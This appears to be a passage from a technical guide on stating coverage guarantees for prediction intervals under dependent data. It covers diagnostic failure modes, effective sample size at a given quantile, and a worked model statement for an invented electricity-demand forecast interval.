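| Clustered misses | The miss rate is much higher after a miss than after a hit, even if overall coverage is on target | Include recent errors in the score, or promise only long-run coverage |
| Drift | Coverage changes steadily from one window to the next, and scores grow or shrink with time since calibration | Recalibrate and shorten the period of validity |
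| Leakage between training and calibration data | Coverage is too low from the start, and errors on unused old data are larger than on calibration data | Separate the data, retrain and recalibrate |
| Too few blocks | The estimate of σ changes greatly with the block length, or normal and Student cutoffs give different verdicts | Collect more data, and treat the test as inconclusive until then |

### A model statement

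A guarantee of "90% coverage" leaves out most of what a user needs to know. The statement should name the risk, what it averages over, δ, the dependence assumption, the effective sample size and the period of validity.

The effective sample size has to be calculated for the coverage level in question. In an experiment on documents, *The Exceedance Design Effect* found that the same 1,000 rows were worth about 217 independent observations for estimating the median and about 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. The correlation between scores can't be used for this calculation because it can miss dependence at a particular quantile. On a set of reading-comprehension questions, the estimated correlation between scores from the same paragraph was close to zero, but the correlation between indicators of whether those scores exceeded the 90th percentile was 0.064.

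The statement below is for an invented interval, calibrated with the normal approximation on a year of data from the chain of bad and ordinary hours. It includes a limit on quarterly coverage. If the interval misses exactly 10% of hours in the long run, fewer than 5% of years include a quarter with coverage below 85%.

> The interval extends 190 megawatts on either side of the one-hour-ahead demand forecast and, in the long run, misses at most 10% of hours. This bounds the fresh-draw risk of this particular interval, averaged over all hours and all recent errors, with δ = 5%, so for about one training sequence in twenty the calibration procedure gives an interval with a higher risk. The bound assumes that the forecast errors are stationary and have short memory, and it relies on a large-sample approximation. The threshold is the 8,023rd smallest of 8,760 hourly errors from 2025, which for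 the 90% level carry about as much information as 970 independent ones. The operator trained the model only on data from before 2025. The bound does not apply to each hour separately. After a miss, the interval misses the next hour about four times in five. The guarantee is valid until 31 December 2026, or until the operator retrains the model or coverage over any calendar quarter falls below 85%, if either happens sooner.
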